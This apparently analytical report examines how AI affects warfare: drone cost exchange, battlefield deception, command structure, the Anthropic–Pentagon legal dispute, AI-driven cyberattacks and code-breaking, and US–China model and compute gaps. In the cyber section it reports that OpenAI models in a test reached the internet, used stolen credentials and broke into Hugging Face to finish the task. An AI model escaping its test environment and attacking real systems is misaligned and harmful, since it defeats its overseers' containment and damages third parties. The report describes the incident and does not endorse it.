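In January 2026, seven researchers at RAND, an American research institute, published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026). They divided war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against delegated command, and cyber offence against defence. They used combat models, history and cost estimates to judge how AI would affect each one. They call the assessment preliminary, and it is better evidence for the direction of AI's effects than for their size.

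On quantity, they use an equation from the First World War, Lanchester's square law:

$$\text{fighting strength} = qN^{2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of aircraft on one side and $q$ is how quickly each one destroys opponents. $N$ is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more aircraft. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, a summary of the study, gives the example of 300 excellent jets against 950 cheap drones, where each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. If both sides fight to the end, the drones win with about 304 left, after losing more than two drones for every jet they destroy.

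The drones could also cost less. Heitzenrater and colleagues estimate that a Chinese J-20, which carries a pilot, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 robots cost about as much as 202 crewed jets. The robots remain the better buy until each crewed jet is worth about 22 of them in combat (4.7²). RAND's researchers think nine to one is probably near the most a side can achieve against a capable rival.

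In the equation, every aircraft can reach the fight and find a target. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have to bring its cheap, short-range drones across an ocean, while China could launch its own from the mainland. Having more aircraft may therefore help China more than the equation implies, unless American forces have bases or ships nearby.

Similar arithmetic applies to air defence. In 2025 CSIS researchers put the cost of a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia makes in large numbers, at about $35,000. The US Army's 2025 budget priced 230 Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptors at $963 million, or $4.2 million each. Defenders often fire two at a target to be safe:

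$$\frac{2 \times \$4{,}200{,}000}{\$35{,}000} = 240$$

So the defender spends $240 for each dollar the attacker spends. This ratio leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. If it was heading for a $50 million radar, it is worth spending $8.4 million to stop it. The ratio also leaves out cheaper defences, such as guns, jamming and interceptor drones. If an interceptor drone costs $5,000 and half of them miss, shooting down a Shahed costs about $10,000, which is less than the Shahed itself costs. AI guidance helps by making cheap interceptors more likely to hit.

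Interceptors are also in short supply, so even a country willing to pay any price would run out. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys at Ukraine, by the Ukrainian air force's count. The manufacturer of the PAC-3 MSE made about 600 of those interceptors in the whole year.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues from such ratios that rules singling out the largest models may miss the AI that does most to make expensive weapons vulnerable, because the software that steers a cheap drone can be small. A country that is behind in frontier models or short of advanced chips can therefore still be strong in this kind of war.

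### Will AI make the battlefield transparent?

Better sensors and faster analysis could make it very hard to hide an army. Heitzenrater and colleagues expect AI to help the hiding side too. Software they call "fog of war machines" could manage decoys, send false radio traffic and time movements for when no satellite is overhead.

Suppose an army has 10 missile launchers and 90 good decoys, and the enemy's AI classifies 90% of each correctly. The AI would flag nine launchers and nine decoys, so half the missiles fired at flagged objects would be wasted. With 990 decoys, it would flag 99 decoys and the same nine launchers, and more than nine in ten missiles would be wasted.

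ScienceBlog also reports a mathematical argument that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. This argument is limited because a finder only needs an answer that is good enough. A stronger argument is that no AI can analyse information its sensors never collected. The balance between hiding and finding will probably depend on whether decoys stay cheaper than the sensors that can identify them as fakes.

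The third contest is over who gives the orders. Heitzenrater and colleagues expect the American military to keep its present approach, mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and local units decide how to achieve it, even if AI lets headquarters see everything and drones act alone. They think front-line units and headquarters will each still know things the other does not, however clever either becomes. Ukraine offers some support. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes an American general who called it "the graveyard of command posts", because drones make large headquarters easy to find. A headquarters that must keep moving, often without communications, cannot direct every squad.

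They advise the US military to use AI to field larger numbers of weapons, deceive the enemy, support mission command (letting subordinates decide how to carry out their orders) and make its computer systems more resilient. Much of this would require the military to give up its habit of buying a few very expensive weapons, and software alone cannot make that change.

### When a company and its government disagree

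The best AI for targeting or planning may belong to a company that wants to limit how the armed forces use it. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

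Both sides had a serious case, which the federal court in California summarised in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic held that Claude was not ready for safe use in either role, while the department held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. A company knows the weaknesses of its own model, but an elected government has good reason not to let a supplier decide which lawful operations it may carry out.

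President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) notes that American forces reportedly used Claude anyway in the attack on Iran, which began on 28 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label meant for products that could endanger government systems. His department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. It cited Anthropic's ability to change the model and an episode in which an executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Officials said they feared the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

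Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and set aside one designation on 27 August. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her finding that the government had no right to impose sweeping penalties mainly because Anthropic had criticized its views. The challenge to the other designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation during a war. MeriTalk reported that, for a time, the company could work with other federal agencies but not with the Pentagon.

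On 25 September the appeals court upheld that second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that a company can create a supply-chain risk with "noble intentions", because the law covers anyone who can manipulate a product so that it fails to work. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not rely on old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law concerned sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being labelled a security threat.

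The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other law, which defines a risk more narrowly. But the second designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

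The American armed forces therefore don't automatically benefit from an American company's lead in AI. The company can refuse to allow some uses, and the government can stop doing business with the company. How much the Pentagon loses without Claude depends on how much better Claude is than other American companies' models, and for some tasks the difference may be very small. A public refusal like Anthropic's seems much less likely in China, where the law requires companies to assist state intelligence work.

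### Chinese and American plans

China's People's Liberation Army expects war to pass through three stages. Mechanised war depends on engines and armour, "informatised" war on networks and precise data, and "intelligentised" war on AI that helps to sense, decide and act faster than the enemy. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentised war as on the horizon. Elsa Kania, an American researcher, found in 2017 that some Chinese military thinkers expected a "battlefield singularity", when combat would become too fast for human minds to follow.

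CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes a Chinese strategy of disrupting American decision-making with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range missiles, which makes large, centralised staffs vulnerable. It recommends smaller American staffs with AI agents. If the Communist Party's desire for control leads the PLA to use AI to centralise decisions, RAND's finding suggests that the PLA will fight worse when communications fail. This is a guess about how Chinese institutions will behave, and nobody has seen the PLA fight with AI.

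Claims about Chinese systems deserve the same caution as claims about Ukrainian and American ones. In 2025 Reuters reported that researchers in Xi'an said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The speed is plausible, but it is not evidence that the assessments were right.

The Pentagon is reorganising around cheap machines. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that its mission includes "winning the cost exchange". A new command of this type needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing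 powers if Congress does not act. Hegseth named the project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which an English army with longbows defeated a larger French one, though Vincent notes that France went on to win the war.

### Errors, data, procurement and training

Automation has caused deadly errors in war. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries working largely automatically mistook a British and an American aircraft for enemies and shot them down, killing three airmen. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises Israel's forces for using undertested AI to recommend targets in Gaza despite known failures. It also casts doubt on whether such models can handle situations unlike those in their training data, which arise constantly in war.

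Good data for training battlefield AI is scarce. By late 2024 one Ukrainian system had collected about two million hours of drone video from the front, which no peacetime army can match. China last fought a major war in 1979. The United States has recent data from Iran, but a campaign against a much weaker air force is a poor guide to a war with China. Even Ukrainian footage goes out of date quickly, because both sides keep changing their camouflage, jammers and tactics.

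Buying drones has proved slow as well. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme, but by the deadline it had reportedly fielded only hundreds. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, describes the new command as an attempt to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep up with the technology. If an enemy learns to jam a drone within weeks, a contract that takes years to change will deliver drones that no longer work.

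Soldiers also have to learn when to trust the machines, since they gain nothing from AI if they reject every suggestion and aren't overseeing it if they accept every one. Telling good suggestions from bad takes practice with the system's actual mistakes, which can change with an update. In late 2026 the Pentagon was still working out who would do this job. The November memo gave officials until 4 December to direct the armed services on career fields for robotics.

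## How does AI change cyberattack and code-breaking?

A cyberattack breaks into computers to steal their data or stop them working. It needs only software and a connection, whereas an army has to build every drone, carry it to the front and replace it after one flight. The software costs almost nothing to copy, and it can reach a power grid on another continent as easily as one next door.

### Why software came first

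Many break-ins exploit a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the programmers never intended. Large programs have millions of lines of code, and few people are good at finding serious mistakes in them, so nobody has looked closely at a lot of old code. An AI company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, each reading a different piece of code.

The results are also easy to check, because an attempted break-in on a test machine either works or fails. Pruet and colleagues observed that AI advances fastest where people can measure success.

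Failed attempts cost little. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs AI models against simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. A model can therefore be useful even if it usually fails:

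$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{chance of success}}$$

If each attempt costs $85 and has a 1% chance of working, a success costs $8,500 on average, probably less than a month's pay for someone who could do the same work.

A shortage of experts has limited what cyberattacks can achieve. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, which blamed Russia, but engineers restored it within hours. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, argues that publicly known operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), he predicts that AI will change this, mainly by making expert-level work less scarce.

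### How Mythos changed official views

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in a very wide range of software without human help. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In Anthropic's test on part of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

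AISI independently tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. AISI counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, among the largest jumps it has seen. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so these results overstate how well the models would do against a well-guarded target.

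In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said, as quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

RAND researchers also changed their assessment that month. In their earlier study, people who used AI chatbots for hacking tasks did not do significantly better than people without them, and almost nobody solved the harder tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the agents available by April 2026 made hacking skills accessible to many more people, even those with no expertise. A chatbot's user still has to understand the advice and carry it out, while an agent can do most of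 the work itself.

In July OpenAI disclosed that a cyber test had accidentally led to a real break-in. Its models found a way onto the internet, combined stolen credentials with previously unknown vulnerabilities, and broke into the AI community site Hugging Face to finish the test, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. By September OpenAI had rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity and was limiting the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.

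On 1 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a significant step up in cyber capability". Two models had solved AISI's hardest simulation, which contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

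At the start of November, British officials had evidence of a surge in newly discovered flaws, but not of a matching rise in attacks that used them. The volunteers and companies who maintain Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in October alone. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

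These two statements are compatible, because the attackers were mostly using old flaws. They combined software that security teams had written for authorised testing with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC judged that AI had made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Standard precautions still work. A company that put off its updates for a year used to have a fair chance of being overlooked by competent attackers, but that chance has shrunk.

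Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but the figures don't show how many. There may also have been fewer separate attacks than reports, since one break-in at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

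On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. A month earlier, NCSC's *Cyber chief* had predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. The campaigns the FBI described began well before that deadline, but the warning does not mean that any attacker had shut off a power company's electricity, which is much harder than targeting the company.

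### Can AI break codes?

An eavesdropper who can break the encryption on data in transit can read it without hacking into the sender's or recipient's computer, and the victim may never find out. Governments have valued this ability at least since Britain read German naval messages in the First World War.

Most secure connections begin with public-key encryption, which lets two computers that have never communicated before set up a shared secret. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but seem very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest such systems, the hard problem is factoring. Any computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the result. Nobody has proved that a fast way doesn't exist either, which is why *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) calls the assumptions behind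 public-key encryption shaky.

In September 2026 the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020, was broken twice in 16 days. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source programs to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines. Weis said many organisations with large data centres could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use.

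These records came from better engineering and left the underlying method as it was. With the best published method, the work needed to factor a number $n$ grows roughly as

$$W(n) \approx \exp\left(1.92\,(\ln n)^{1/3}\,(\ln \ln n)^{2/3}\right)$$

By this formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, an increase that is within reach. A 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum on the web today, takes about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one. Improving existing programs won't close that gap, so the serious danger to RSA is a better factoring method.

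AI has started to find better methods for attacking other codes. In July Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, after about 60 hours of work, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The model also sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, by a factor of 200 to 1,000, according to Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption*. Neither result threatened any system in use, because HAWK is only a proposal and the real AES scrambles the data at least ten times, compared with seven in the weakened form. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can verify a complete break like the one on HAWK by running it, but human experts need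 much longer to confirm a subtle speed-up like the one on AES.

Two more discoveries became public within days of each other, and people confused them. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some "post-quantum" codes. Governments want everyone to adopt these codes because they should withstand future quantum computers. The papers describe an attack that would need a quantum computer of astronomical size. Separately, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in codes that people use now, and had told the US government privately. Neither the companies nor the government has said which codes these are or how serious the weaknesses are (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

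On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, published two notices. A joint statement from the NSA and two other agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA's own notice said that, together with quantum computing, they were a "significant threat", and told operators of national security systems to hurry to post-quantum codes. The notices differ mostly in their time horizon. Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in order to read them later, so a code that falls in 2032 exposes secrets sent in 2026. The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the problem to an inequality. There is trouble if

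$$x + y > z$$

where $x$ is how long the secrets must stay secret, $y$ is how long it takes to change codes and $z$ is the time until someone breaks the old one. If secrets have to last ten years, the change takes three and the break comes in eight, the last messages sent under the old code become readable five years too early.

### The request for a pause

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the story, says any further work was to stay within a small team that coordinated with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that Google had reported similar but more limited progress, and that the companies thought they could plausibly break current encryption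 with enough computing power, though they had not done so. It was unclear whether all of them had paused. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. The NSA has since denied that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum codes by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, but did not announce a pause.

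They cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, favours care in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The argument is good against a long pause but weaker against a short one, since spies cannot steal a method from American laboratories that have not worked it out. But a pause could not delay a Chinese laboratory that is close to finding the same method itself, and in that case American defenders would lose their early warning.

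### Does attack or defence gain more?

AI will probably help attackers more than defenders for the next few years, because finding a flaw is faster than removing it everywhere. Someone has to write the fix, test it and distribute it, and then millions of owners have to install it. A hospital may not be able to restart its machines right away, and some industrial equipment cannot accept updates.

A fix can help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. The research group Epoch AI tested this with Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to the group's *Open-weight models*. A delay of a few days in getting fixes to users was tolerable when writing an exploit took a skilled person weeks.

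In the long run, AI could favor defenders. Suppose a new program contains 100 flaws and each AI search finds 90% of the remaining flaws. The developer searches three times before release, leaving 10 flaws after the first search, one after the second and most likely none after the third. An attacker with the same AI then has almost nothing to find. Attackers can't stop the developer from searching first and continuing until the AI finds no more flaws.

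The example assumes that both sides have equally good AI. If the attacker's model can find a kind of flaw that the developer's model always misses, searching again will not help the developer. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives other reasons for doubt. Defenders have to protect everything while attackers need to succeed only once, and the best models are becoming more expensive to run, which probably hurts the side with more to check. People will also go on choosing weak passwords and falling for phishing emails, even if the code is secure.

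RAND's study of four contests in warfare concludes that defence will have the advantage in the long run. That seems right for new software from companies with access to the best models, but it is much less clear for old, unmaintained software, which societies tend to keep for decades. Green argues, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, that there could be no better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, since everyone is changing codes anyway. Weak candidates for the new codes can fail before anyone depends on them, as HAWK did.

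The assumption of equal AI matters most between great powers. In RAND's 2026 exercise "Cyber Surprise", players faced a China that had taken the lead in AI for cyber operations. Such a lead would be hard to detect, because a flaw that an attacker has found but not yet used leaves no trace. Each flaw also loses its value once the victim fixes it, which would give the leading country a reason to strike early in a crisis. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) also discusses surprise and first strikes in cyber conflict. CSIS ran an exercise on AI-enabled cyber threats with members of two House committees in July 2026. Such exercises can show leaders which decisions they might face, but they are not evidence that China has such a lead.

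### When everyone else catches up

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, trailed the best closed models by six to seven months on cyber tasks. AISI had put the gap at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so the numbers do not show that the gap has started to grow again.

Mythos Preview appeared roughly six or seven months before October, so restricting it gave defenders about half a year. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* had already argued in June that the restrictions no longer served a purpose. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban users, but anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it.

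AI hacking tools help criminals a lot, because criminals rarely need the best model. They can choose their victims, and a six-month-old tool is good enough against a clinic that is two years behind on its updates. AI also lets a small state do things that only a few large intelligence services could do before. A small state will still struggle to do lasting damage to a major power, because that requires knowledge of particular targets and access to them, which can take years to build.

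Small states are also worse placed to defend themselves. When an American company limits its best model to trusted testers, those testers get a head start on fixing flaws in their software. A ministry in a country without this access may have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability, which criminals can download the same day.

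## Which country is ahead, and how can anyone tell?

Whether the United States or China is ahead in AI depends on what you measure. American companies have the best models and most of the chips, while China has more spare electricity and installs far more robots. Even on model quality alone, estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models anywhere from about two to eight months behind American ones. Some of that range reflects real change during the year, but much of it comes from differences in method.

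### How far behind are Chinese models?

The usual method is to give many models the same tests, combine each model's results into one score, and find when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Those data run to December 2025, but American models still led the index in October 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

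More recent estimates are shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, about four months behind the best closed ones in September. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind on 3 December, meaning that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

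That number depends a lot on the day it is measured. Moonshot unveiled the model on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached that score. It released the weights on 4 November, which made the gap 64 days, and by December the gap was 93 days although neither model had changed. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better. Comparing lags at release is fairer. By Raschka's method, these were 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. China seems to be catching up, though this is based on only three releases. The method also leaves out Chinese models with closed weights, such as ByteDance's, which could be closer to the frontier.

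The choice of tests matters at least as much. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results implied that the model was about two months behind, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some were not public, so no developer could have trained a model on those questions. DeepSeek's model scored 96–97% on three mathematics contests, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it scored 44% on a private test of translating programs between programming languages, against 78% for GPT-5.5, and 32% on hacking puzzles, against 71%.

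CAISI combined these results on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800:

$$3^{(1260-800)/200} \approx 12.5$$

On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, and DeepSeek wants customers, so both have a stake in the result. CAISI's figure still deserves more weight, because a developer that picks its own tests can leave out the ones its model does badly on.

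Respectable indexes can disagree about who is ahead. In the week when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Anthropic's best models still scored higher than Kimi, but anyone who took OpenAI as the American standard could have concluded that month that China had caught up.

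All these estimates measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. A strategist would rather know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which nobody can measure until it happens. On 3 December the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. A Chinese model could reach 368 in much less than 93 days if progress in China speeds up, or take much longer if chips run short.

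### Where does the 2.7% gap come from?

In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index, a widely read annual survey, reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7%. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview 1,464 on Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464, so the reported gap is the percentage difference between two user-preference ratings.

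Such ratings work like those of chess players, and only the difference between them has a meaning. It predicts how often people will prefer the higher-rated model:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-39/400}} \approx 0.56$$

People would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. That gap is small, but expressing it as "2.7%" makes little sense because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the gap would become 39/464, or 8.4%.

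The trend that ends with this figure also mixes two units. The coverage gave the May 2023 gap as 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, based on scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests with right answers. The final figure is a ratio of preference ratings, so subtracting it from the earlier gap doesn't measure progress.

Votes also leave much of a model's ability unmeasured. Most people ask questions that several models can answer well, and they cannot easily judge a long proof or a large program. On CAISI's scale, which is built almost the same way as Arena's, Opus 4.6 scored 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a task were about three times as high. The Arena and CAISI results cover different Chinese models and are only loosely comparable, but the contrast suggests that a model can please users nearly as much as its rival and still fail at many more hard tasks.

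Other percentages need similar care. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and a record-low 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3%. If the best model scores 90% on a test and its rival scores 6% less, or 84.6%, the rival makes about 50% more mistakes. That matters a lot if each mistake is a failed repair to a power grid's software. And as both models approach 100%, the gap disappears even if one model is still better. For this reason, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to compare models from different years on one fixed set of tests.

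### How much computing power does each side have?

Compute is harder to count than test scores, because many owners keep it secret. Researchers usually express it in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip.

The most detailed public study of a Chinese site is *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which examines Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around each building. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity shows roughly how much power its computers can draw. They excluded one group of buildings because it had so few cooling towers that it probably held no powerful AI chips. The remaining four buildings had room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of them were running, because the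 images showed water vapour above cooling towers and coloured smears from fans that were moving as the satellite recorded them.

Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales from about four months before each building opened to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because each step adds error. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. In a broad search of Chinese hubs, Cottier and Bye found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

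This gap can also be measured in time. A Google site in Nebraska was the world's most powerful in August 2024, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and the record has since doubled every seven months. One of China's largest AI sites in late 2026 is therefore about as powerful as the world's largest was about 27 months earlier, a far longer lag than the one between models.

One site is weak evidence of a whole country's compute, though. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all the compute Chinese organisations can use, wherever it is.

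| How China gets the compute | H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so China could use around 14% of them. Without the rented chips, its share is 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure of 10%. A colleague who worked backwards from what Chinese models need for training and use also arrived at about 2.8 million. This agreement is encouraging, but the estimate could still be far off. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after news of a single case, in which Supermicro executives allegedly planned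 to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

H100-equivalents measure how much arithmetic a chip can do, but not how fast it can fetch data from memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for sale in China, counts as only about 15% of an H100 but is arguably better at running a finished model. Chinese chips, by contrast, often do less useful work than their ratings imply because of their software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs.

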